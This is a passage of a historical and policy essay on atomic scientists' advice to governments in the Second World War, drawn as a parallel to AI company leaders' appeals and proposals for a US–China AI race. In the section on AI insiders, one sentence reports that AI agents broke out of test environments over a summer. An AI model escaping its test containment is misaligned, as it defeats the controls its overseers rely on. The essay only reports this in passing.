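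Roosevelt had approved only a small inquiry. Wellerstein told Grace that the committee was meant to fund experiments on whether bombs or reactors were feasible in the current war. *Before there was Oppenheimer there was Vannevar Bush* (Blank, 2023) puts its early spending at $6,000. In 1940 the committee became part of Bush's new National Defense Research Committee, and Briggs remained its chair. By 1941 the Americans had concluded that reactors were probably feasible and that bombs would probably take too much effort.

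### The British report

Frisch and Peierls were refugees working in Birmingham, and the British kept them out of secret radar work, which left them free to think about uranium. Their memorandum described a specific weapon to officials, a 5 kg bomb with the force of several thousand tons of dynamite. Ord quotes their argument that no shelter would protect people against it, so the best answer to a German bomb was "a counter-threat with a similar bomb". They wanted production to start at once, even if Britain never meant to attack with the bomb.

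They gave the memorandum to Mark Oliphant, the Australian who headed their department. He sent it to Henry Tizard, a senior adviser on air defence, and within weeks Britain had a group of physicists, the MAUD committee, checking the idea. The request was easy to grant because it cost little and other physicists could test the calculation.

In July 1941 the committee reported that 10 kg of uranium-235 would make a bomb equal to about 3,600 tons of TNT, and that a plant costing $20 million could produce ten a year. Ord compares these figures with what happened. The Hiroshima bomb was about four times as powerful and used five or six times as much uranium-235, so the forecast was respectable for one made four years ahead. But the American plants cost more than forty times the British estimate, an error that probably made the report more persuasive. The Americans kept underestimating the cost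 after they had committed themselves. In late 1942 Bush forecast $400 million, about a fifth of the eventual cost.

The British sent their report to Briggs, who filed it away without showing it to his own scientists. In the summer of 1941 Oliphant flew to the United States, partly to find out why nobody had replied. He told Ernest Lawrence about the results, and the two pressed for action in Washington. Szilárd later said that Congress should create "a special medal to be given to meddling foreigners" and give the first one to Oliphant.

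Ord lists Bush among the people who held the American programme back, while Wellerstein calls him probably the most important single person in getting it started. Each description is accurate for a different period. Bush had little reason to spend heavily on a weapon that his own experts thought impractical, and he changed course once the British gave him grounds to think those experts were wrong. He took control of the research away from the Uranium Committee in late 1941, and the Army came in during 1942. Ord describes the programme as stuck under that committee for three years, which is about a year too long.

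Cameron Reed, a physicist at Alma College, notes that the official historians Hewlett and Anderson date the fundamental decision to 9 October 1941, when Bush discussed a British report with Roosevelt and Vice-President Henry Wallace. Wellerstein puts more weight on mid-1942, when Roosevelt approved full-scale production, a step no other country took during the war.

Roosevelt also decided on 9 October to limit discussion of policy to himself, Bush, Wallace, Stimson, the Army chief of staff George Marshall, and James Conant, Bush's deputy. The atomic scientists, who had asked for the programme, lost any official say in its purpose. Bush then told them to leave policy alone and help make the bomb. Ord, who thinks this was a large mistake, finds in Bush's diaries that one aim was to silence Lawrence and Arthur Compton, the physicist who later ran the Chicago laboratory.

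### Did the letter start the Manhattan Project?

Many popular accounts say that Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt led to the Manhattan Project. The Library of Congress says this, and the Nuclear Museum has "no doubt" that the letter was vital. OSTI makes the more modest claim that Roosevelt's approval of uranium research in October 1939 was the first of many decisions that led to the project.

*A bomb without Einstein?* (Wellerstein, 2014) doubts that much would have changed without Einstein's letter. Roosevelt had already heard about fission. The Naval Research Laboratory was looking into uranium, and if nobody else had set up a committee, Bush's organisation would probably have done so in 1940. Most importantly, the committee that resulted from the letter had not persuaded anyone to build a bomb by early 1941. Wellerstein thinks that if nothing more had happened, the United States would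 probably not have had one ready by the summer of 1945. Grace reached a similar view. According to MIRI's summary of her study, the committee "does not appear to have caused the later acceleration" of the American work.

The letter may still have helped the plutonium work along. The committee paid for some early experiments, and Wellerstein grants that it kept several physicists on uranium who might otherwise have gone into other war work. Fermi's graphite measurements led towards the Chicago reactor, and the reactor led to plutonium. If that work had started six months later, the plutonium bomb might not have been ready before the war ended. The uranium bomb depended much less on it. But the British report explains far better than the letter why the United States decided to build a bomb at all.

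The letter may even have hindered the government action it was meant to prompt. It led to an official uranium committee under a cautious chairman, and the British naturally sent their report there. American physicists who worried about the bomb in 1940 could also assume that the government was already dealing with it. Nobody knows whether a committee formed a year later, under Bush, would have acted more quickly.

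Wellerstein traces part of the fame of Einstein's letter to the government. Officials included a copy of it with many of the early Smyth Reports they distributed in 1945. Einstein was a famous pacifist, and if even he had thought the work necessary, it was harder for others to object.

### Bohr's proposal

Bohr escaped from Denmark in September 1943 and learned in England how far the Americans had got with the bomb. Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, explained Bohr's thinking in lectures that The New York Review of Books later published in shortened form. Bohr expected the alliance with the Soviet Union to break down after the war and an arms race to follow. He believed that countries could control atomic energy only in an "open world", where nobody could hide a threat to everyone else's security. He therefore wanted Roosevelt, or someone speaking for him, to talk to Stalin about the future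 before the bomb was finished. Bohr argued in a later memorandum that if the Americans waited until they had the weapon, the approach would look like coercion, to which "no great nation can be expected to acquiesce".

Ord describes this as a plan to share the weapon with the Soviets, but in Oppenheimer's account the first step was only a conversation. Ord also writes that Bohr convinced Roosevelt, who then sent Bohr to persuade Churchill. CERN Courier puts the meetings in the same order, but Oppenheimer's account and the dates in *the thinkability of nuclear weapons 2b7*, by the blogger johnw, suggest a different order.

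Early in 1944 Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice, told Roosevelt about Bohr's ideas. The President sent back a word of encouragement, which Bohr received second-hand and took to England that spring. Churchill kept him waiting for five weeks, then saw him on 16 May for half the promised hour. Churchill spent much of that time arguing with his scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, the Frederick Lindemann who had helped Szilárd with his patent. Bohr's son Aage, who was there, said that Churchill lectured them "like schoolboys". Bohr (1944) tried again six days later in *Bohr Letter to Churchill*, and Oppenheimer knew of no reply.

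Bohr met Roosevelt only after this, on 26 August. They talked for an hour and a half, and Bohr left greatly encouraged. Less than four weeks later, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, Roosevelt and Churchill initialled a secret note, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (Roosevelt and Churchill, 1944). They rejected the suggestion that the world be told about "tube alloys", the British code name for the project, with a view to international control. They also ordered enquiries to make sure that Bohr "is responsible for no leakage of information particularly to the Russians".

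Bohr probably never convinced Roosevelt, though he may have done so in August, with Churchill then changing Roosevelt's mind in September. On 22 September Roosevelt called in Bush and Cherwell. Bush's *Memo of Conference* (1944) describes him as "very much disturbed in regard to security" and anxious to know whether people trusted Bohr and how Frankfurter had found out about the project. Wellerstein also warns against relying on visitors' impressions of meetings with Roosevelt, who seldom explained himself and often left people with only half the story. Bohr's optimism after a friendly talk is much weaker evidence of Roosevelt's views than what Roosevelt signed.

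The suspicion of Bohr had little basis. Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), dated 23 September, records that neither Bush nor Groves saw much danger of Bohr being indiscreet about the more secret parts of the work. Still, an invitation to Russia from the Soviet physicist Peter Kapitza gave some grounds for suspicion. Bohr declined, but the invitation came up at the White House.

His proposal had also changed as it passed from person to person. Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb, but Bohr had wanted a private talk with Stalin. Bush believed that Bohr favoured using the bomb as a threat against Germany and keeping the peace afterwards through British and American control, which was close to the opposite of what Bohr wanted. Bohr spoke softly and wrote long, tangled sentences, and Oppenheimer remarked that even wise men could fail to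 understand him. A single page with one request might have worked better.

Bush would have been a natural ally. He thought an exclusive arrangement with Britain could badly damage relations with Russia, but he kept this to himself on 22 September because Cherwell was in the room. Three days later, according to a second *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), he complained to Stimson that Roosevelt had negotiated with Churchill without consulting his American advisers. The agreement was so private that after Roosevelt's death American officials had no authenticated text of it. Stimson had to ask the British for a copy, and Churchill sent him a photographic one in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

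Ord thinks Bohr's plan risked little, because Soviet spies were already reporting on the project. This is true in hindsight, but Roosevelt did not know how much the spies had learned. Nobody knows whether Stalin would have responded to a frank approach. When Einstein heard of Bohr's failure, he suggested that the two of them contact leading scientists in other countries themselves, but Bohr talked him out of it.

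### Demonstration, warning and petition

By the spring of 1945 Germany was nearly beaten, and Szilárd had begun to worry about what the United States would do with the bomb. Einstein gave him another letter of introduction to Roosevelt, but the President died on 12 April. The new administration sent Szilárd to James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State. Szilárd recalled Byrnes arguing that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars, which Ord calls a terrible reason to drop a bomb.

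Colleagues in Chicago took a more formal route in June, when a committee of seven under James Franck, a German refugee with a Nobel Prize, produced the Franck Report. They argued that if the United States used the bomb on Japan without warning, it would lose the trust it needed for international control and set off an arms race. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of many countries in a desert or on a barren island. Franck took the report to Washington and left it with Stimson's office without seeing him.

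By then Stimson was relying on the Interim Committee, which he had set up to advise on atomic energy. The committee asked a scientific panel of Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton whether a harmless demonstration could make Japan surrender. Ord writes that the panel considered many options and reluctantly concluded that a demonstration could not. The panel wrote, "we see no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

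The panel reasonably worried that the bomb might fail in front of its audience, and that an explosion in an empty place might not impress the Japanese government. A demonstration would also use up a scarce weapon, though this was a less serious problem because by mid-August the factories were close to supplying another bomb about every ten days. The weakness lay more in the question the panel had to answer, which was whether a demonstration would end the war. The Franck committee cared mainly about relations after the war, and the panel could answer no without addressing that concern.

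The panel separately recommended that the United States talk to its allies about the future before it used the bomb. The Interim Committee agreed on 21 June, and Truman was to raise the matter with Stalin at the Potsdam conference in July. There, Truman walked over to Stalin without his interpreter and remarked that the United States had a powerful new weapon. Stalin wished him luck with it. Oppenheimer thought this was "carrying casualness rather far". The government had formally accepted the scientists' advice, but it never had the discussion with Stalin that they wanted.

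Szilárd's petition for clear surrender terms was the last attempt. He gave it to Compton, rather than sending it through Byrnes as Ord says. Compton passed it up through the Army to Groves, who held it until 1 August. Truman was still in Europe then and almost certainly never read it. He did publish terms at Potsdam on 26 July, but they did not mention a new weapon.

Groves was about the worst person to depend on. The historian Barton Bernstein writes in *Leo Szilard* (1987) that Groves had once wanted to lock Szilárd up as a security risk, but Stimson stopped him. Szilárd had listed his hobby on a security form as "baiting the brass", which did not help him. Ord adds that the petition led Groves to act against Szilárd and dismiss many of its signers.

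### Why some advice moved policy

Access to powerful people mattered less than one might expect. Szilárd never met Roosevelt, yet his letter led Roosevelt to set up a committee. Bohr was one of the most admired physicists alive and met both Roosevelt and Churchill, but he ended up under suspicion. The petition would have failed even with a better route to the president, since Byrnes had already heard Szilárd's case in person and rejected it.

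Good advice could still fail if it went through the wrong people. Briggs delayed the British report for months by doing nothing with it. Oliphant got round him by going to people who understood the physics and could secure funding. Bohr's friends also went round the officials, but they used a judge who was not supposed to know the secret, so Roosevelt's first question was about the leak. Bohr might have done better to win over Bush and Stimson first and let them take the idea to Roosevelt as their own. Bush was good at this, and often persuaded Roosevelt to approve one of his ideas and then presented it to everyone else as Roosevelt's.

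The timing of scientists' advice on restraint made it less likely to succeed. Bohr made his case before the bomb existed, so officials could put him off. By June 1945 the bomb was nearly ready, and the government had spent three years and two billion dollars preparing to use it. A better time was probably late 1944, after the Allies learned that Germany had no bomb. But the officials who might have reconsidered the project then had agreed not to ask the scientists about policy.

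Whether advice succeeded seems to have depended most on what the official already wanted. In 1939 Roosevelt wanted protection from Hitler, and in 1941 Bush wanted to know what could decide the war. Advice to build the bomb served those aims. Bohr and Franck asked leaders to give up an advantage for a benefit that might come years later, if the Soviet Union cooperated. Six cases from one war are not enough to determine how much each factor mattered, particularly since all the successful advice also came with a small first step. Even so, nobody in this period persuaded an American president to do less with the bomb than he had intended.

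### When a warning speeds up the danger

To warn Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb, Szilárd and Einstein had to tell him that a bomb might be possible. Frisch and Peierls went further and explained how to make one. A government that believes such a warning has a reason to start its own programme. In 1947 Einstein said he would have "done nothing" if he had known the Germans would fail. Frisch defended his decision by arguing that the idea was fairly obvious and that some German had probably had it too. Given what the scientists knew at the time, Frisch's position is stronger, because staying silent would have meant relying on Germany to be slow.

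The larger problem was that the bomb's purpose changed after the scientists had handed over the idea. Frisch and Peierls imagined a deterrent, and Roosevelt apparently started from the same thought. Wellerstein has looked for later signs of what Roosevelt intended. The report on which Roosevelt approved the production programme in June 1942 covers plants and budgets in detail, but its only mention of military uses is a suggestion that a committee should someday consider them. A year later, Roosevelt and Bush briefly discussed using the bomb on Japan. Groves recalled much later that Roosevelt asked in December 1944 whether it could be ready for use on Germany. None of the people directing the project seems to have asked whether the original reason for it still held. Joseph Rotblat, who worked at Los Alamos, did ask, and he left in late 1944 because it had become clear that Germany had no bomb.

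A scientist in 1939 could have tried to build such a review into the warning. The letter to Roosevelt could have asked for intelligence on the German project as well as for uranium and money, and set a date for reconsidering the work if Germany turned out to be far behind. Ord suggests that the government could have commissioned written advice from the scientists on how to use the weapon, without committing to follow it. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, did this kind of work during the Cold War. A president could have ignored all of this, but Stimson and Bush were worried about relations with Russia by 1944, and a standing group of advisers would have given them advice they could use.

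### AI insiders appeal to governments

The experts who warn governments about AI in 2026 include the heads of the companies that build it. In July, AI companies endorsed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate across borders. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised that his company would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. The Associated Press reported that both men briefed the United Nations Security Council on 23 September.

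They had far better access than any of the physicists, but were asking for something the American government did not want. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice-President J. D. Vance said that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", a remark Glaser quotes in *How Scientists and Engineers Can Help Shape Technologies* (2025). Two days after Amodei's essay, Axios reported that President Trump had dismissed the need for guardrails on AI other than a strong and smart president.

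The government did take some steps that autumn. On 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue with China. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which no court can enforce. Like the Uranium Committee, these first steps required little of the government and could lead to something larger or to very little. It is also unclear how much the appeals influenced them, because AI agents had broken out of test environments over the summer and given officials their own reasons to act.

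Amodei and Altman have one advantage over Bohr, who could not slow the Manhattan Project himself. As company heads, they can give evaluators access to their models without waiting for the US government. But they profit from the technology, so officials may suspect that rules written with their help would mainly burden smaller rivals.

Their warnings could also backfire, as the early warnings about uranium did. An official who hears that AI may soon give one country a decisive advantage can conclude that his own country must get there first. Amodei at least makes his proposals alongside his warning, whereas the scientists of 1939 left the question of control until later. But he lacks a body like the MAUD committee, with enough expertise to check the claims and no stake in selling the product. Britain's AI Security Institute already does some of this work. If governments want to know whether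 the companies are right, they could give such institutes full access to unreleased models and send the findings to more than one official, so that one official cannot file them away, as Briggs did with the MAUD committee's.

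## Racing Germany and denying it materials

Fearing a German bomb, the Allies tried to build one first and to slow Germany down by destroying its heavy water and buying up uranium ore. They knew very little at the time about what the German physicists were doing. In 1942, just as the Americans committed themselves to building a bomb, Germany gave up on building one for use in the war.

### The German programme

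The German Army took over fission research when the war began, and in September 1939 it called leading physicists to Berlin. Erich Bagge, who helped set up the project, recalled that its first task was to find out whether nuclear energy was feasible. The Army would have welcomed a firm no almost as much as a yes, because a no would have meant the enemy could not use it either.

By 1941 Heisenberg thought a bomb was possible in principle, using either uranium-235 or plutonium. According to *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939–1945* (2016), he expected both routes to take many years and to be beyond Germany's means in wartime, and probably beyond its enemies' means too. The Army had little need of a new weapon while Germany was winning, and once the war turned against Germany in the winter of 1941–42, the Army needed weapons it could use soon. In January 1942 it passed the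 project to a civilian research council but kept paying for some of the work. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, offered to support a small reactor as a possible source of electricity.

After that, the project never grew beyond laboratory scale. Nine institutes shared the work, and their directors set their own research agendas. In a review of Mark Walker's *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, Reed (2025) lists poor coordination, low priority and limited resources among the causes of its failure.

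The experiments were small too. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor work in different countries, describes a team stacking 6,800 kg of uranium oxide in a cylinder, with paraffin as the moderator, and lowering it into a pit of water. It came nowhere near a chain reaction, and Heisenberg concluded that neither paraffin nor ordinary water would do. Heavy water worked better. *An Early History of Heavy Water* reports that Heisenberg and Robert Döpel built a device in Leipzig that gave out 13% more neutrons than its source put in. Ord dates this to April 1942, three months before the Americans got a similar result. Heisenberg later saw this as the moment when the physicists could have asked for a much larger programme, but they did not, and an accident then destroyed the device. The German physicists' last reactor, in a rock cellar at Haigerloch in 1945, never sustained a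 chain reaction.

Germany could probably have afforded a bomb. Ord points out that it spent more on the V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. It was shorter of physicists than of money. Half the German nuclear physicists whose work others had cited before 1933 emigrated, and some worked on the Allied bomb.

Historians still argue about whether Heisenberg wanted to succeed. The 2016 account, which is favourable to him, describes him as very happy to escape a moral decision about a large bomb project. It also says he could not at first believe the news of Hiroshima, which is consistent with a sincere belief that a bomb was too hard to build. But Heisenberg himself later recalled that when Field Marshal Erhard Milch asked how soon America might have a bomb, Milch was told 1944. Heisenberg's motives matter less for judging the Allies than for judging him, because the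 Allies could not see his motives and needed to know only whether Germany was building factories.

### What the Allies knew

American fear of a German bomb peaked in the summer of 1942. On 22 June Arthur Compton wrote to Bush that if the Germans knew as much as the Americans did, they should be dropping atomic bombs on the United States in 1943, a year before the American bombs were due. Compton had no access to intelligence about Germany. He reasonably assumed that German physicists were as good as his own and had started earlier, but he also wrongly assumed that their government had backed them. His warning supported his request for faster work on the American bomb. He seems to have believed the warning, but his superiors had no independent way to check it.

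Ord finds it surprising that the British and Americans spied so little on the programme they feared most, especially since they were willing to risk lives to sabotage it. Groves did not appoint a group to collect intelligence on the enemy's atomic work until late 1943.

The British had better sources, including Paul Rosbaud, an Austrian chemist who worked for the scientific publisher Springer in Germany. They could follow Heisenberg's movements easily and saw no sign of industrial construction. By the end of 1943 they had concluded that the German project was making no real progress, and they told the Americans. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018), a popular account, claims that they had a strong clue earlier: by the summer of 1942 a Norwegian informant had told them that heavy water was going to only two addresses in Germany, a physics institute in Berlin and a factory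 in Leipzig, and they did not share this. Even if the story is true, the clue would have shown only that Germany had no large heavy-water reactor yet, and could not have ruled out a uranium-235 separation plant elsewhere.

Groves made a similar objection to the British conclusion. In January 1944 he wrote to Field Marshal John Dill, the senior British officer in Washington, that he agreed a German atomic weapon was unlikely. But he would not accept that conclusion as final while reports persisted that Germany had enough raw material and while nobody had explained its scientists' early interest.

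Failing to find a programme is evidence against it, and how much depends on how easily one could have hidden. Suppose, as an illustration, that the Allies had started out thinking a large German programme as likely as not, and that their spies had an 80% chance of noticing one if it existed. If they noticed nothing, the probability of a large programme would fall to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 17\%$$

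A second, independent search of the same quality would lower it to about 4%. By 1944 the Americans also knew from their own experience how big such a programme had to be, and therefore how hard it would be to hide. Groves was right that some doubt remained, but he had set a standard of proof that almost no intelligence could meet before Germany surrendered. Preston (2017) describes how fear led people to assume the worst where information was missing.

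His civilian superiors gradually became less worried. In February 1944 Stimson told members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy. In June he told some of the same men that the country had been in a serious race at the beginning.

The best evidence came from the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists. Groves sent it to find out how far the Germans had got, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*. The mission began in Italy, then followed the advancing armies through France into Germany, seizing documents, materials and finally the physicists. In November 1944 its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to have one in a reasonable time. Groves seems not to have been fully satisfied until the following spring.

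### The man who left

In the autumn of 1944, a British colleague told Joseph Rotblat that there was no German bomb to deter, and Rotblat then resigned from Los Alamos. He was the only scientist to leave the project for that reason. Security officers suspected him of spying, and Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear war planner, writes that they threatened to deport Rotblat if he told colleagues why he was leaving.

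Other motives may have contributed. His wife was trapped in Poland, and he later recalled Groves remarking at a dinner in early 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Russians. But his reason for resigning applied equally to many colleagues who had also joined because of Germany, and they stayed. By then they had spent two years on a fascinating problem and were close to solving it, and the war with Japan had given the bomb a new use. Einstein, who regretted his letter in 1947, had no part in the project after writing it and never had to decide whether to leave.

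### Whether racing was a mistake

Haydn Belfield, then a researcher at Cambridge, argued in 2022 that the atomic scientists had not been racing anyone. Germany had decided against a large programme in 1942, and neither Japan nor the Soviet Union had a serious one during the war, so the Manhattan Project did not deter anyone from using a nuclear weapon. In his view, its main effect was to bring nuclear weapons forward, perhaps by a decade. He thinks countries might have found it easier to agree on controls if the weapons had arrived after Stalin's death in March 1953.

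He pairs this with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. American analysts predicted that the Soviet Union could soon have several hundred intercontinental missiles, perhaps as early as 1959. Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks on the problem at RAND and saw no point in joining the pension plan. The United States hurried to build missiles of its own. In 1961 a new estimate put the Soviet total at four, against about forty American missiles.

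Ord, by contrast, thinks racing was a reasonable way to keep Hitler from being the only leader with a bomb, because Germany had started early and had the industry to build one. He concedes that signs of American work slightly sped up the German project, so the race probably raised the chance of a German bomb even as it lowered the chance that Germany would have the only one.

The two men disagree less than this suggests. Belfield grants that the scientists were arguably right given what they knew, and Ord accepts that Germany never came close to a bomb. Belfield also criticizes how little the scientists knew, and he seems right. Before the Americans committed to production in 1942, Compton's guesses were a poor substitute for agents in Germany, and better intelligence would have cost very little compared with the factories.

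His estimate of a decade is much weaker. It assumes that the United States would not have spent so much in peacetime, yet his own example of the missile gap shows that it would when it feared a rival. Soviet physicists also knew about fission and would have continued their work after the war, if more slowly. Information alone might not have stopped the Manhattan Project, since only one scientist quit the project after the Americans learned the truth about Germany's programme in late 1944. Good intelligence would probably have mattered most in early 1942, before the government had built the plants, when officials could still have chosen a slower programme without writing off any investment.

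### Heavy water

The first attempt to deny Germany a material succeeded. The material was heavy water, in which a heavier form of hydrogen called deuterium replaces the ordinary kind. Only the Vemork plant, near Rjukan in Norway, made it in quantity, because separating it takes a great deal of electricity. In March 1940, a few weeks before the Germans invaded, French agents removed the plant's entire stock of about 185 kg. The Germans captured the plant but had to build up a new stock.

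The Allies then attacked Vemork and its product four times:

- In November 1942 two British gliders carrying commandos crashed in Norway, and the Germans killed the survivors.
- In February 1943 Norwegian commandos blew up the cells that concentrated the heavy water. The Germans had the plant running again within months.
- In November 1943 American bombers hit the site and killed Norwegian civilians.
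- On 20 February 1944 Norwegian saboteurs sank the ferry that was carrying the last shipment across Lake Tinnsjø, killing 18 people, most of them civilians.

The bombing did little damage to the heavy-water cells, but it persuaded the Germans to move the heavy water to Germany, which is why the barrels were on the ferry. *An Early History of Heavy Water* says the Germans worried mostly that further raids would endanger the production of explosives at the same works.

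It is hard to say how much all this delayed a German reactor. Ord thinks it unclear whether Germany ever received enough heavy water for a plutonium programme. The Haigerloch reactor held about 1.5 tonnes of heavy water and was still too small to run. Without the sabotage, the physicists would have had more heavy water sooner and might have got a reactor running before the war ended. They would then have needed much larger reactors to make enough plutonium for a bomb, a chemical plant to extract it and a way to make it explode, and nobody in Germany was building any of these.

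### Uranium ore

Every route to a bomb began with uranium, so ore was a more attractive target than heavy water. The richest known deposit was in the Belgian Congo, and Szilárd had wanted to keep it from Germany in 1939. His idea came too late for the ore already in Europe. Germany captured more than a thousand tons of Congolese uranium compounds when it overran Belgium in 1940, and Allied soldiers did not recover most of this until April 1945. Germany never gained control of the mine, and the mine's director had shipped a large stock of ore to New York.

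In 1944 the United States and Britain set up a joint trust to buy uranium around the world. By the end of the war, Ord reports, they controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore. They now wanted to keep uranium from the Soviet Union as well as Germany. When Soviet officials asked their American ally for a kilogram of pure uranium, the United States sent some it had deliberately made impure. In March 1945 Groves had American bombers destroy a uranium works at Oranienburg, near Berlin, because the Red Army was about to capture it.

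These measures caused real difficulty for the Soviet Union, which had only a couple of tonnes of uranium in 1943. But Soviet teams found a stock in defeated Germany. Kurchatov, their scientific director, said it brought forward their first plutonium reactor by about a year. They then mined more in eastern Germany, Czechoslovakia and Central Asia. Low-grade ore is common, and a state that wants a bomb badly enough will pay to process it.

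Controlling a large share of the uranium market was also less useful than it sounds, because a bomb needs a fixed amount of uranium. The Hiroshima bomb held about 51 kg of uranium-235, which makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. Perfect separation would yield that much from about 7 tonnes of natural uranium, and Ord puts the actual requirement at about 10 tonnes. The whole American plutonium programme used about 500 tonnes. If the world's high-grade ore had held 10,000 tonnes of uranium, a round number chosen only for illustration, the 10% outside Allied control would have been enough to run that programme twice.

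Buying up ore also had a political downside. A Soviet spy, probably Donald Maclean, reported in February 1945 that the Americans and British were cornering the market. The Soviet government could reasonably take this as evidence that its allies were already working against it.

### When blocking a step causes delay

Ord's tree diagram of what a bomb required helps explain why these efforts achieved so little. A country had to complete every step in a vertical sequence, but only one of any side-by-side alternatives. At the top, it needed the basic ideas, a major political commitment and the development of a bomb. The bomb could use either uranium-235 or plutonium. For uranium-235, a country could try centrifuges, magnets or diffusion through a porous barrier. For plutonium, it needed a reactor that used either graphite or heavy water.

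Blocking one of several alternatives delays a rival only if it was the quickest one left. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a country can build a plutonium bomb in 3 years by way of graphite or in 4 years by way of heavy water, and that it follows whichever is faster. With $G$ and $H$ for the two times, it finishes after

$$T = \min(G, H)$$

Sabotage adds 2 years to the heavy water route. Closing graphite means that the country cannot use it at all.

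| Action | Graphite route | Heavy water route | Bomb after | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 years | 4 years | 3 years | – |
| Sabotage heavy water | 3 years | 6 years | 3 years | 0 |
| Close graphite | Closed | 4 years | 4 years | 1 year |
| Both | Closed | 6 years | 6 years | 3 years |

The two actions together delay the country by 3 years, although their separate effects add up to only 1. An opponent who can take only one of them should close off the graphite route. If someone else has already closed it, sabotaging heavy water adds 2 years of delay.

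Germany was roughly in this last position, because it had already given up on graphite. The attacks on Vemork therefore targeted the only approach to building a reactor it was still pursuing.

If a country works on all the necessary steps toward a bomb at the same time, the slowest step determines when it finishes. Suppose it needs 2 years to collect uranium and 3 years for everything else. Denial that adds 1 year to the collecting causes no delay, since both would then take 3 years, while denial that adds 2 years delays the bomb by 1 year. In 1945 the Soviet Union was so short of uranium that the supply of ore determined how soon it could finish its first reactor, so denying it ore did some good for a while.

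A missing step can also make every other obstacle irrelevant. From 1942 Germany lacked the political commitment at the top of Ord's tree, so losing its heavy water probably did not delay a German bomb, however much it delayed the reactor. The Allies did not know this, and given what they knew, a few raids against a single plant were a precaution that took few resources, though sinking the ferry killed civilians.

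The diagram has limits, some of which Ord points out. It does not show the order of the steps, and all five powers began designing reactors before they knew that a reactor could supply material for a bomb. It also leaves out indirect connections, such as what reactors taught physicists about uranium. It lists only the routes someone has thought of. American and Soviet engineers gave up on centrifuges during the war, but small teams made them work soon afterwards, with about fifty times the efficiency of the other methods, so an opponent who guarded only the routes known in 1945 would have missed the most efficient one.

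### A crash programme for AI

Some Americans now want to race China to superintelligence (AI much more capable than any human), as the Allies raced Germany to the bomb. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In *The Project* he predicted that the US government would take charge of the leading companies' work by 2027 or 2028, in partnership with them if not by outright nationalisation. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

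In *The Free World Must Prevail* he compares the military power of superintelligence with the twenty or thirty years of technical advantage that let an American-led coalition destroy Iraq's army in a hundred-hour ground war in 1991. He thinks a lead of a year or two in superintelligence might have the same effect. He adds that private companies cannot protect their models from Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should command such a weapon. He also argues that a large lead would be safer, because the United States could stop for six months if something looked wrong, which it would not dare to do if it were only two months ahead.

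The most prominent reply is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They agree that superintelligence could upset the balance of power, but they draw the opposite conclusion. If China believed that an American project was about to give the United States permanent dominance, it would have a strong reason to sabotage the project first, by hacking it or even attacking its data centres. The United States would do the same to a Chinese project. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and want governments to use it to deter any bid for dominance. They argue that a vast, publicly known Manhattan Project for AI would invite such sabotage.

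Their reply shows that Aschenbrenner's premises support his conclusion less well than he thinks. The more decisive a lead would be, the more dangerous it is to be seen pursuing it. But the Norwegian raids give some reason to doubt that sabotage would deter for long. Germany repaired Vemork within months, and the Allies had to keep attacking. A company can copy a trained model to another building in hours, and an attacker might not know where all the copies are.

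Secrecy would also be difficult. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), based on a year of research, says the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories already, and warns that a national project would be hard to secure. This is a reason to improve security whether or not the government runs the work. A government project that failed to keep its secrets would mostly speed up its rival's progress.

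So far the government has not followed the plan. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked the predictions in May 2026 and found that most of those about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course, but most of the political ones had not. The laboratories had not merged, Congress had not voted trillions, and the democracies had not formed a coalition. These results are provisional because some of the deadlines run to 2028.

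Before the United States commits itself to an AI race, it should learn more about who else is racing than Compton knew. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. In December 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, trailed the best closed ones by four to eight months. These estimates rest mostly on test scores of models that companies have released, so they could miss a secret model. They may also overstate the abilities of models trained for the tests.

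China is therefore a much closer competitor than Germany was in 1944, but a small gap in test scores does not show that its government is racing to build superintelligence. The "AI Plus" plan that Beijing published in August 2025 mainly aims to spread AI through industry and public services. Beijing could still have a secret plan, so American analysts face much the same problem as Groves did, though they have better tools because satellites can photograph large data centres and chip purchases leave records. Belfield suggests also watching for top researchers who suddenly stop publishing, which is how Soviet physicists guessed at the American bomb.

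The seven-month figure also matters for Aschenbrenner's argument from safety. If the United States used six months of that lead to make a model safe, it would have about one month left. Chinese developers might slow down too, since they learn a good deal from American models, but no American government would want to count on that. A seven-month lead would allow a short pause, but it couldn't replace an understanding with China.

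### Chips as the new uranium

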